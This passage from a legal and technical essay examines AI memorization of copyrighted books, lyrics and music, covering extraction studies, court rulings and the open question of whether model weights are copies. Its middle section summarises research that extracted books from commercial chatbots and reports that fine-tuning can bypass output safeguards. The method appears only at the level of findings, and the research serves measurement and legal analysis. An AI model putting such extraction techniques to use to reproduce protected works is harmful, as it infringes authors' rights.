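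Model size and repetition in the training data do not fully explain how much a model memorizes. Llama 3.1 70B covers about 49.1 per cent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, whereas the similarly sized DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B cover 3.9 and 5.8 per cent. It is not known whether the DeepSeek and Qwen models were trained on the complete book. But Meta trained every Llama model on Books3, and the newer ones typically memorized more than older ones of about the same size. Developers' training choices evidently matter a great deal, though researchers cannot yet predict which books a given model will memorize.

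### Commercial systems

Commercial chatbots are harder to test, because outsiders cannot see the token probabilities and often do not know what the training data contained. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025 on thirteen books, eleven of which were in copyright in the United States. They supplied a short opening from each book, asked for more and compared the output with the original. To rule out chance matches, they counted only near-exact stretches of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

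| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact stretch | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.40 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.40 |

The figures can't be used to rank the systems, because each comes from a single run and the researchers used different settings for each system. They also mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, so the results are closer to worst cases than to typical ones. Even so, most of the experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. The researchers found no sign of extraction for a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the systems to have trained on it. Newer systems may behave differently, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface by late November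 2025.

Percentages can also make a long copy look trivial. The 4 per cent extracted from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words. The six seconds sampled from James Newton's recording were about 2 per cent of the piece, but 2 per cent of a 300-page novel is six pages.

Safeguards in commercial systems limit extraction but do not reliably prevent it, and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new material) can make the model output text that it otherwise would not. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce as much as 85 to 90 per cent of a book. According to Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, some of the largest claims about fine-tuned models rest on weak measurements. Cooper wrote the note in September 2026 after plaintiffs and prospective plaintiffs had asked about *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*.

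The percentage counts every match of five or more consecutive words, pooled from a hundred attempts at each excerpt. Together, the attempts produced roughly a hundred times as much text as the book contains, so a phrase such as "two cups on the table" can easily match by chance. Some matching names and phrases may also have come from the prompts, which summarised each excerpt. In 24 of the paper's 243 results, the score was between 20 and 51 per cent even though no single attempt matched its excerpt for more than twenty words in a row. The paper does not include the same test on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how much of the score was false.

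Cooper accepts that the paper's longest continuous passages, up to about 460 words, are genuine extraction, but disputes the percentage. Cooper has some stake in the dispute as a co-author of all the other measurement studies described here. Still, the objection to five-word matches doesn't rest on Cooper's authority, because the ten-token Wikipedia test showed how often short matches occur without memorization. Cooper also separates memorization and extraction from market substitution, which concerns whether a copy could replace the original. Scattered fragments are a poor substitute for buying a book if a reader needs the book to put them in order.

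### Images and music

Researchers have found memorization outside text too. Lemley and Cooper cite a study that extracted training images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and another on models that complete computer code. The fifty-token test also works for code, which is a sequence of tokens, but it does not apply directly to image generators that remove noise instead of predicting tokens. Researchers can compare generated images with training images instead, but then they have to decide how similar two images must be to count as a match.

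A generated music track can copy a song's composition, its recording or both. A test that compares only the sound would miss a copied melody in a new voice, and one that compares only the notes would not distinguish a copied recording from a new performance of the same song, even though American law treats the two very differently.

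## Whether a memorized work inside a model is a copy

Researchers have extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B. Suppose a company downloads that model and uses it only to summarise meeting notes. If the company had saved the e-book and never opened it, it would have a copy of the novel. Whether the downloaded weights are also a copy is unsettled. Lemley and Cooper note that courts and litigants paid little attention to this question before November 2025, because most lawsuits concerned the training data or the outputs.

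### What depends on the answer

In American law a copy can infringe even if nobody ever looks at it, and courts have counted unused copies of software when calculating damages. If memorized text is a copy and no defence such as fair use applies, a developer infringes as soon as training leaves a protected passage in the weights, and later precautions cannot undo that infringement.

If a memorized work inside a model counts as a copy, the consequences are greatest for companies that publish their weights. OpenAI keeps its main models on its own servers, so the number of copies stays small. But each download of a Llama model from Meta would make another copy of every memorized book, and the people downloading it would be copying too. Lemley and Cooper think this makes little sense as policy, since publishing a model does not make it more harmful. A novelist could reply that it does in one respect,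 because a company that has released its weights can't block copied passages the way it could in its own chatbot.

Courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies. The New York Times has asked for the destruction of every GPT model and training set that incorporates its articles. Ordering OpenAI to remove only the articles would be less drastic, but nobody knows how to reliably delete a particular work from a trained model, and attempts can damage the model's other abilities. Buying licences for just the memorized works is also impractical, because the developer would have to find them first. Cooper and colleagues used more than a year of graphics processor time to test about 0.1 per cent of the books in Books3.

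A filter that stops every copied passage solves the developer's problem if only outputs matter, but it does not remove a copy contained in the weights. The filter might still help the developer argue that the copying was de minimis, or too trivial to infringe. American judges have excused films that briefly showed an entire artwork in the background because viewers would hardly notice it. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a passage users cannot practically extract from a model could count as trivial for the same reason. No court has extended the doctrine that far, and Lemley and Cooper cite a study that found de minimis arguments usually fail.

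### Two rulings in November 2025

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in reply to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular training text and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on both the model and the outputs. The judges compared the original lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and found the texts too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. They concluded that the lyrics were in the model's weights, and that this was a reproduction even though the weights only encode probabilities.

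A week earlier, an English judge reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, claimed that Stability AI had trained the model on millions of Getty's pictures. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty accepted by the end of the trial that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom and dropped its claims over training and outputs. That left secondary infringement, which covers later dealings with infringing goods, such as importing them, so Getty had to show that the model was an "infringing copy".

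In the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that Stability's model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. She accepted that an electronic model could be the kind of article the law covers, but found that the weights did not store the photographs and that a single training image had only a limited effect on them. She rejected Getty's main argument that the model was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying photographs, whether or not the finished weights kept any of them.

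The two judgments conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Munich judges considered particular lyrics that the model had reproduced nearly word for word. Smith considered a theory that did not depend on the model having kept any particular photograph. An English judge could follow her and still find that a language model contains a copy of a novel, if the novelist proved memorization. The rulings do differ on how to describe weights in general, and developers and copyright owners now cite whichever supports their position.

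Both cases went to appeal, but neither appeal appears to have produced a judgment by late 2026. Mills & Reeve reported that OpenAI said it intended to challenge the Munich ruling, and Lemley and Cooper describe that case as under appeal. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* quotes her calling the point "both novel and important", with possible effects on software generally. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026.

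In July 2026 the Munich court repeated its view when it ruled against the music generator Suno in a case about six German songs and ordered it to pay damages (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*). The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists memorization in the model as one of four separate infringements. The judges reasoned that a model from which people can recover the original must have copied it, and they compared the weights to JPEG and MP3 files, which save space by discarding detail. The court treated the memorization as a reproduction in Germany, although it placed the copying for training in the United States. A developer that trains abroad could therefore infringe German copyright by bringing the finished model to Germany. Getty sought the equivalent result in England but did not get it.

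### The argument that the weights are a copy

The US Copyright Office reasoned in 2025 that weights are stored on a disk or other physical medium, so anything they contain is fixed there, and a fixed embodiment of a protected work is a copy. Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cited no case for this. Few people dispute that the weights are fixed, but it is harder to settle whether they contain protected works. OpenAI's defence was that its models contained no lyrics.

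By Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, a model has memorized a work if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that work. The Copyright Act's definition of a copy covers any object from which a machine can reproduce a work, so weights from which software can reproduce chapters of a novel are a copy of those chapters. The weights don't need to look like a book, since the ones and zeros of an e-book don't either.

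The compression argument treats a model as a copy of everything in its training data, not only the works it has memorized. In 2022 Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said the company had compressed 100 terabytes of images, about two billion of them, into a file of two to four gigabytes. Plaintiffs suing the company have quoted the remark. But that is one or two bytes per image, enough to store one or two letters of text, and no file that small could hold two billion recognisable pictures. Training does compress data in a technical sense, because a model that predicts text or images well can be used to describe them with less information. This shows that the model has captured general regularities, but not that it has stored any particular picture.

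The average also obscures exceptions. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, and Cooper and Grimmelmann answered that the blur is uneven, with the memorized works perfectly sharp. The compression argument therefore holds for the first Harry Potter book in Llama 3.1 70B, where there is evidence that the detail survived, but it can't be extended to every book Meta used.

The wording of the Copyright Act will not settle whether a memorized work inside a model is a copy. Under the Act, copies are objects in which a work is fixed, and a work is fixed when its embodiment was made "by or under the authority of the author". Read literally, this definition excludes pirated books. Courts have always ignored that literal reading, and Lemley and Cooper conclude that judges will have to rely on purpose and policy instead.

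### Objections and replies

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case against treating memorized text as a copy. Haviv and colleagues argue that the law has cared about whether people can retrieve a work, not merely whether the information is present. An encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key holds as much information as a readable one, but arguably is not a copy. A PDF reader can open a readable file without knowing anything about its contents, whereas researchers who extract a book from a model use their knowledge of the book to choose prompts, try many times and often feed in text from the book itself, as Cooper and colleagues did with *The Great Gatsby*. Haviv and colleagues liken this to restoring a deleted file with special tools and effort.

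They also point to brain scans. Scientists have used these to reconstruct pictures that people were looking at, and nobody concludes that the brain contains a copy of the picture. On this view, successful extraction shows that a person could make a copy with the model's help, and the person who writes the prompt makes it. They cite a 2008 ruling on Cablevision's remote video recorders, in which the federal appeals court in New York held that the subscribers who pressed the button had made the recordings, not the company.

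Lemley and Cooper reply that the brain-scan comparison gets causation backwards. A scanner records only indirect traces, and a separate system trained on other pictures turns them into an image. In extraction, the model being studied produces the text itself. A prompt may affect whether the memorized text comes out, but it does not put the text in the model. Tests on books the model had never seen confirm this.

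That reply is convincing about where the text comes from, but less complete about effort, which is the main point of the objection. The coverage tests on *Gatsby* require a copy of the book, whereas a model produced the first Harry Potter book when given only its opening words. Haviv and colleagues accept that some models could contain copies, and they would look for something like an "oblivious" PDF reader, which adds no knowledge of its own. Ordinary text-generation software comes close to that standard when given a phrase most fans know by heart. The two sides may therefore disagree less about Harry Potter than about most other books.

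The Cablevision argument is also incomplete, because it explains who makes the copy on a user's screen but does little to settle whether the weights already contained one before any user had pressed anything. A developer could argue instead that no one deliberately made the copy in the weights, because no one decided that the model should keep that novel. Lemley and Cooper mention this as a possible ruling. Such a ruling would excuse the first accidental memorization more easily than the decision to keep distributing a model after learning what it contains.

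The legal scholar Oren Bracha argues instead that copyright protects expression and should not reach copying that is merely physical and communicates nothing. Lemley and Cooper like this view as policy but doubt that it is American law. Courts have protected unpublished letters that the author never meant the public to see, and have generally refused to require that a copy communicate anything.

According to Lemley and Cooper, two other critics think that metaphors have misled the debate. Aline Larroyed's *The Fallacy of the File* (2025) argues that memorization is a figure of speech, that a model does not store files, and that the idea is therefore irrelevant to copyright. Matthew Sag accepts that some memorization matters legally but rejects the compression argument, because the word makes people think of MP3s. Lemley and Cooper answer that "memorization" and "compression" have exact technical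 meanings, which hold even if the everyday images are imperfect. This seems right against Larroyed, since 304 pages came out of a model whether or not we call that memorization. Sag's objection is stronger when applied to how judges use the images. The Munich court compared the weights to MP3 files, but an MP3 plays the whole song every time, whereas a model may hold only the chorus and produce it in one attempt out of fifty.

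### The functional test and four comparisons

Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to adopt a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if people can extract the work with relatively little effort. Under this test, Llama 3.1 70B would contain a copy of the first Harry Potter book, because a short prompt produces the whole text every time. It would not contain a copy of *Sandman Slim*, which Meta also used in training, unless someone finds a better way to extract it. The answer would depend on the model and the work, so it would be wrong to say in general that models are or are not copies.

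A compressed music file is clearly a copy, even though it omits some of the original sound. It also produces the same result every time, which a model does only for the works it has memorized most strongly.

Microsoft Word clearly does not contain a copy of *Hamlet*. A person can produce the play with Word, and the program has every letter the play needs, but that person would have to type the play in. Lemley and Cooper conclude from this that the important question is how much a user must put in to get the work out, which can range from a file name to the entire text.

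The video game *No Man's Sky* generates each planet when a player reaches it, using a fixed set of ingredients and some randomness. Lemley and Cooper think a court would say that planets nobody has visited are not in the game yet. Their closest precedent is *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), in which the Ninth Circuit found that new level files for a game infringed, even though they contained none of its pictures, because they told the game which pictures to display. That ruling suggests that instructions can infringe, but it depended on the game storing the protected pictures in ordinary form, which a language model does not do.

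The hardest case is a passage that a model generates once in 1,000 tries. The model surely did not already contain the other 999 outputs, or a file that fits on one computer would hold more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Lemley and Cooper find it odd to say that it contained only the infringing one all along. They tentatively think such a model holds the ingredients and not the finished product, so there is probably no copy until someone generates one. They acknowledge the opposite intuition, that the model does contain a copy, since the memorized passage may be 100,000 times as likely as any of the alternatives.

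Counting the yes-or-no answers needed to pick out a matching output helps to place this case between the file and Word. Ten answers can pick one item out of 1,024, so about ten would single out the one output in 1,000 that matches. The table applies the same measure to a passage of 37 words. The rows about models assume that the user has already supplied the fifty tokens before the passage, and the last row assumes that the passage has about 200 letters and spaces.

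| Source of the passage | Yes-or-no answers needed to get it |
|---|---|
| A file containing the text | 0 |
| A model that reproduces it on half of all tries | 1 |
| A model that reproduces it once in 1,000 tries | 10 |
| A model that never saw the book, for the book's most predictable passage | about 50 or more |
| Typing it into Microsoft Word | about 950 |

On this measure, the one-in-1,000 passage is far closer to a stored file than to Word, which counts against Lemley and Cooper's conclusion. But the user's practical position supports their conclusion. A novel has about 2,000 such passages, each needing its own ten answers, and nobody without the book could tell which of the 1,000 outputs was correct. Courts have never counted information this way, and a judge who cares about the harm to authors might reasonably give more weight to the practical point.

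Whether a passage can be extracted with "relatively little effort" also depends on the extraction method. Software that searches for the most probable text can return a passage every time, even if ordinary sampling would produce it only once in 1,000 tries, so the same weights would hold a copy or not depending on which program the user runs. As extraction methods improve, a company could release a model that contains no copy of a novel by the best tests available, then find two years later that it has been distributing one, even though the weights haven't changed. This is hard to reconcile with Lemley and Cooper's own insistence that memorized text is in the model whether or not anyone can extract it.

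They do not defend the test as good policy. They would prefer a rule based only on infringing outputs, which Congress could create by deleting the word "reproduced" from the definition of a copy. Courts might reach the same result by analogy with streaming, where American judges have held that data buffered for about a second is not a copy. In April 2026 the EU Court also held that streaming does not create a copy. The analogy is weak because a buffer empties, while a model's weights stay on disk for years.

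### The claim that every model is a derivative work

Some plaintiffs tried to avoid having to prove memorization by arguing that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. The Copyright Act gives owners control over derivative works, such as translations and film versions. In 2023 the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* called this argument "nonsensical", and another judge rejected a similar claim in *Andersen v. Stability AI*. Later claims that every output is a derivative work also failed in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024) and, for a music generator, *Justice v. Uncharted Labs* (2026).

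American courts treat a work as derivative only if it is substantially similar to the original's protected expression, and a model's weights, a list of billions of numbers, do not resemble a novel like *Sandman Slim*. These rulings give little guidance on works the model has memorized. A novelist who can show that the weights yield most of her book has evidence of similarity, but she can then claim that the weights are an ordinary copy, so she gains little from calling them a derivative work.

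### The difference from a finished record

None of the sampling cases had this problem, because a finished record always plays the same sounds. The judges in the "Vogue" case had no reason to ask whether the recording contained the horns even when no one was playing it.

In music sampling, the closest analogy to a memorized passage is the producer's working copy, such as a horn hit saved in a sampler before anyone has decided whether to use it. Court rulings on sampling focused on the released track and barely addressed the working copy, so they offer little guidance on whether a work memorized in a model's weights is a copy. The analogy is also imperfect because a producer chooses each sound and knows where it is stored, while Meta could not have listed in advance the books that Llama would memorize.

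Under the European test for recordings, a sample in a form unrecognisable to the ear is not a reproduction. This doesn't favour developers just because nobody can hear a song by inspecting a model's weights, since the same is true of an MP3 file. The EU Court was describing what a listener hears when the track plays, so applying its test to a model would mean running the model first. That brings back the questions of which prompt to use and how many times to try it.

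## How much reproduction in an output infringes

A developer can be liable for an infringing output even if the weights that produced it are not a copy. Lemley and Cooper report that most American suits over generative AI are about training, but in a growing number the plaintiffs claim that outputs match or resemble their works.

The copyright owner first has to show that the output was copied from the work. A model that generates a line from a novel that was not in its training data has not copied the novel, just as two authors who happen to write the same sentence have not copied each other. A songwriter suing another songwriter usually has to prove that the defendant had a chance to hear the song. In a suit against an AI company, the training data can prove that the developer had access to the work. The judge then applies the substantial similarity test to the protected expression in the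 output.

### Length and importance

In 1979 *The Nation*, a political magazine, obtained the unpublished manuscript of former president Gerald Ford's memoirs and ran a 2,250-word article based on it. The article quoted about 300 words of Ford's own prose from the roughly 200,000-word manuscript. *Time* had agreed to pay $25,000 to print an excerpt before the book came out, but after the article appeared, the magazine cancelled the excerpt and refused to pay the half it still owed. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against *The Nation*.

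The majority accepted that the quotations, at 0.15 per cent of the manuscript, were a small amount. But the editor had picked some of the strongest passages, including Ford's account of pardoning Richard Nixon, and the majority agreed with the trial judge that the magazine had taken the heart of the book. The quotations also made up 13 per cent of the article, which the majority treated as evidence of how valuable Ford's words were to the magazine. A high share of copied words in the new text can therefore count against the copier, although a low share does not help the copier, as *Newton* showed.

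*Harper & Row* was a fair use ruling, and the fact that the manuscript was unpublished weighed heavily against *The Nation*. A chatbot that repeated 300 words of a published memoir would have a stronger fair use defence. Justice William Brennan, in dissent, thought 300 words a reasonable amount to quote when reporting on a president's memoirs. So the case doesn't make 300 words a limit, but it does show that copying only a tiny percentage of a work is no defence in itself. That matters for a system like GPT-4.1, which reproduced 4 per cent of the first Harry Potter book, more than ten times as many words as *The Nation* quoted.

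The same words can be a large part of one work and a negligible part of another. Suppose the chorus of a 120-word song lyric is the invented line "I left the porch light burning so the rain could find you," sung three times. The line accounts for 36 of the lyric's 120 words. If it appeared once in a 90,000-word novel, it would account for only 12 words.

| Source of the twelve words | Share of the original | Likely result in the United States | Likely result in the EU |
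|---|---|---|---|
| The chorus of the song | 30% | A strong claim, because the line is what listeners remember | A strong claim |
| A description in the middle of the novel | 0.013% | Too little to infringe | A possible claim under *Infopaq*, if the words express the author's own creation |
| The last sentence of the novel | 0.013% | Uncertain, and probably too little on its own | A stronger claim than for the description |

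The fifty-token memorization test would miss a model that reproduced this whole chorus once, because the line is too short to count.

### Articles, novels and lyrics in American courts

The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023 and attached 100 examples in which GPT-4, given the opening of an article, reproduced long passages of the rest nearly word for word. If those examples are accurate, the amount copied is hard to defend as trivial. The companies have argued mainly about how the Times obtained the examples and who is responsible for them. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, in New York, refused to dismiss the newspaper's claims about the models' outputs.

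A group of novelists complained about a detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* that ChatGPT had written in its own words. In October 2025, Judge Stein held that a reasonable jury could find the summary substantially similar to the novel, because it retold the plot and described the characters Martin had invented. He had earlier dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting over bullet-point summaries of its news articles. The results are consistent because copyright protects Martin's invented plot and characters but not the facts in news articles. But the October ruling worries people who write study guides and encyclopedia entries, since it might apply to their summaries too.

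Neither ruling decided that any output infringes. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the claim can continue. At the next stage, summary judgment, a judge rules on the evidence without a trial. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026), the last briefs were due on 6 November 2026, and as of March there was no hearing date.

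Litigation over song lyrics is further along. Music publishers led by Concord sued Anthropic in October 2023 over 499 works. Some of their examples were simple requests for a song's lyrics. In another, a user asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude for a new song about the death of Buddy Holly, and it produced large parts of Don McLean's "American Pie". In January 2025 the court approved an agreement requiring Anthropic to maintain safeguards against lyrics in Claude's outputs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit*. Two months later Judge Eumi Lee denied the publishers an injunction because money could compensate for any harm.

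Both sides have asked Lee for summary judgment, the publishers on infringement and Anthropic on fair use and non-infringement, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's case tracker, *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that at a hearing in late October 2026, Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue.

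Her complaint is understandable, because the categories need different treatment. A full lyric supplied on request takes the whole work and serves the same purpose as a licensed lyrics site. Four lines quoted in an essay about the song take less and serve a different purpose. The "American Pie" output is large, and the user didn't ask for it. A single ruling that Claude's lyrics do or do not infringe would have to ignore these differences.

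### News summaries and "very short extracts" in the EU

A Hungarian court sent the EU Court its first case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs web portals in Hungary, sued Google over answers from the Gemini chatbot. Gemini looks up web pages while it answers, so its replies can copy straight from an article. The company relies on a right that a 2019 EU directive gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, rather than on copyright in its articles.

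That right has an explicit exception that lets internet services use individual words and "very short extracts" of a press publication without permission, according to the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2025). The directive sets no word limit. Like Company argued that at most the title should be usable without permission, and that the limit should not grow with the length of the article, because the owners of long articles would then lose the most, according to the law firm CMS. This would be very different from the American rule, under which the share of the original always matters.

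Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) disagreed with Like Company in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, arguing that summaries fall outside the right if they paraphrase an article and use only very short extracts. Google funded their study, though the argument follows fairly naturally from the text of the exception.

On 3 November 2026 the EU Court received advice from Advocate General Maciej Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*. His proposed test has two parts, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release:

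- whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall;
- whether the answer merely reports the article's facts, or reuses its form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

If answers about an article systematically do the latter, the provider normally also infringes the publisher's right to make the article available to the public.

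Under the second part, copying must be both recognisable and extensive enough to replace the article. This threshold is far higher than the one the EU Court set for sound recordings in *Pelham I*, where any recognisable fragment is a reproduction. Both rights exist to protect an investment, but only the publishers' right has an exception for very short extracts, which partly explains the difference. Szpunar also wanted to prevent publishers from gaining a monopoly over the news itself.

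Like Company's own example probably fails the test. In July 2023 one of its sites reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Gemini for a summary of the article. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the answer gave the dimensions of a special pool and said critics feared for the dolphins and the environment, none of which was in the article. Invented details can mislead readers and embarrass the publisher, but they aren't copied from the article. Rijo also notes that Szpunar refused to treat paraphrase as automatically safe and rejected Google's argument that a publisher who puts an article online for free has agreed to its reuse by chatbots.

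The opinion does not bind the judges, who had not yet ruled as of early December 2026. Even if they adopt the test, it would govern only the press publishers' right. A journalist or publisher who claims copyright in the same article could still rely on *Infopaq*, under which copying eleven words might infringe.

### How often ordinary users receive copied text

OpenAI replied that the Times's examples were unrepresentative. In January 2024 it called regurgitation "a rare bug that we are working to drive to zero" and said the newspaper had used prompts containing long excerpts of its own articles, many of them years old and widely copied on other websites. In court OpenAI added that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts. These points are plausible, since repetition in the training data and long prompts both make extraction easier. They explain how the Times got its examples, but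 they are little evidence of how often other users get copied text.

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave popular chatbots ordinary tasks, such as writing a story, an essay or a tutorial, and looked for strings of at least fifty characters that also appeared word for word on the internet. Up to 15 per cent of the chatbots' text consisted of such strings. In the worst cases, an entire answer was already online. Text that people wrote for the same kinds of task overlapped far less. Asking a chatbot to be original lowered the average overlap but did not eliminate the worst cases.

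The 15 per cent figure is not a rate of infringement, because it counts matches of only fifty characters, or about ten words, and a stock phrase like "there are a number of factors that contribute to the" is long enough to count. The comparison with human writers helps, because people use stock phrases too, and the chatbots still overlapped more. But the method misses passages with a word changed every few lines and books that are not on the open web. The most useful finding for a copyright case is that the long copies are concentrated in a few answers.

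Company records could settle much of this dispute. In January 2026 Stein upheld an order that OpenAI give the plaintiffs 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. If one conversation in a million contained a passage from their works, the sample would include about twenty such conversations. Sony Music is waiting for similar records in its suit against the music generator Udio. A judge ordered Udio to produce a sample of its prompt and output logs by 18 December 2026, and the two companies hired a neutral statistician to help make the sample representative, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026).

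When a judge asked about the risk at the EU Court's hearing in Like Company's case, Google's lawyer acknowledged that statistical systems cannot completely rule out reproducing existing text, Eunseo Hong reported for Courthouse News. But he said there was no evidence of it in that case.

A copy that would otherwise infringe still infringes if the model rarely produces copies. A song that samples a famous record infringes even if its producer has released a thousand others that sample nothing. In the United States, an owner who registered in time can claim statutory damages, normally at least $750 for each work infringed, however many copies the defendant made. A low rate of copying can also produce many copies. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day, so a copy in one answer per million would mean 2,500 copies a day. Frequency matters more for assessing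 market harm, deciding whether to grant an injunction, and deciding whether the company or the user is liable.

### Whether the user or the developer made the copy

American law holds a company directly liable if it made the copy itself. When the copy appears on a user's screen, AI companies can argue, as Cablevision did about its recorders, that the person who pressed the button made it. That argument fits a user who pastes in half an article and tries a thousand times to get the rest. It fits the "American Pie" example badly. A Cablevision subscriber chose which programme to record, but the user who wanted a new song about Buddy Holly did not choose the McLean lyrics that Anthropic's system produced.

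If the user is the one who infringes, the owner can try to hold the company liable for contributing to it, but must identify users who infringed. In March 2025 Lee dismissed the publishers' first attempt because it was not enough that users might ask Claude for lyrics, and some of the prompts had come from the publishers' own side (Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025)). An owner cannot infringe its own copyright, so outputs that its investigators requested do not show that anyone else infringed, though they remain good evidence that the model memorized the lyrics. In October 2025 she let an amended version proceed. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb, she ruled that the publishers had plausibly alleged that Anthropic knowingly allowed Claude to output lyrics and profited from it.

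The Supreme Court made such claims harder in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* in March 2026. Cox, an internet provider, had kept serving customers whom record companies had repeatedly reported for piracy, and in 2019 a jury awarded the companies $1 billion. The justices ruled for Cox, holding that a company that supplies a service to the public is not liable merely because it knows some customers will use it to infringe. The copyright owner has to show that the company intended infringement, either by encouraging it or by offering a service tailored to it. Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) counts the decision among the most important of the year's first half.

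It is therefore probably no longer enough for the publishers suing Anthropic to allege that the company knowingly allowed infringement. Intent would be hard to prove, because Claude does many things besides printing lyrics and Anthropic has agreed to maintain safeguards against reproducing them. *Cox* did not change the rule on vicarious liability, so the publishers can still argue that Anthropic could have controlled the infringement and profited directly from it. They can also argue that Anthropic made the copies itself. *Cox* does not help a developer against that claim, because it concerned an internet provider, which only carries data that other people choose, whereas a chatbot company's own system composes the answer.

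*Cox* is most helpful to companies that publish their models' weights. Meta does not run the computers on which other people use a downloaded Llama model, so the claim that it made those outputs itself is weak, and after *Cox* the claim that it contributed to them is weak too. But these companies are also the most exposed if a memorized book in the weights counts as a copy. OpenAI directly controls nearly every output of its models, so *Cox* helps it less, but it is also less exposed if the weights count as a copy.

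Szpunar's proposal for Europe puts more responsibility on the provider. It would make a chatbot company liable if reusing articles is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent infringement. A company that knows about the problem and does nothing could therefore escape contributory liability in the United States but still be liable in the EU.

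### Imitations and copies in generated music

Copyright in a sound recording does not cover independently made imitations, so generated music raises a question that text does not. An AI music generator computes a new sound file instead of cutting pieces out of existing recordings. It typically predicts compact codes for short stretches of audio, which another program turns into sound. Suno, which makes one of the best-known generators, argued on this basis that its outputs contain nothing like a sample of a training recording and so cannot infringe the copyright in one.

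The argument works for most outputs but not for compositions, because copyright law has no exemption for imitating them. The table gives the likely legal position in the United States if the company has no licence.

| Output | Recording copyright | Composition copyright |
|---|---|---|
| A new song in a band's general style | No infringement | No infringement |
| A new song in a voice that closely imitates a singer's | No infringement, though some states protect a performer's voice | No infringement |
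| An existing song with a new voice and arrangement | No infringement | Infringement |
| An almost exact match of a famous track | Disputed | Infringement |
| A second of a famous shout inside a new song | Disputed | Probably no infringement |

Suno's argument is weakest when an output almost exactly matches a recording. The Act covers copies that recapture the actual sounds of a recording "directly or indirectly". Like Suno's model, an MP3 player computes sound afresh from stored numbers, and people don't call the result an imitation. If a model memorized a track closely enough to reproduce it, the output depends on the recorded sounds in much the same way. Suno can reply that a tribute band also learns by listening to the record, but the band makes the sounds with its own instruments and voices, and no two takes are identical.

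Evidence could help to distinguish imitation of a song from reproduction of its recording. A model that has learned only the song will reproduce the notes and words, which any band could perform. One that has memorized the recording may also reproduce incidental details of the session, such as a late drum beat, a breath before the second verse or the echo of a particular room. A court could compare the output with the released track and with other takes of the song by the same band. If the output is much closer to the released track than any other take is, imitation is an unlikely explanation.

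In their 2024 complaints against Suno and Udio, the record companies pointed to outputs that contained what sounded like the short vocal signatures producers and singers put on their tracks, such as Jason Derulo singing his own name. A signature lasts about a second and contains almost no composition, so it resembles the horns in "Vogue" more than a copied chorus. The companies mainly used the signatures as evidence that their recordings were in the training data, and they are good evidence of that. A claim that a signature infringes in its own right would test the de minimis rule.

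Wang (2026) goes further in *Play It Again, HAL*, claiming that the outputs of music generators often reveal significant portions of the original works. "Often" is hard to support because Wang wrote the article in early 2025, when the public evidence was mostly examples that plaintiffs had prompted for. Udio's logs should better show what its customers receive.

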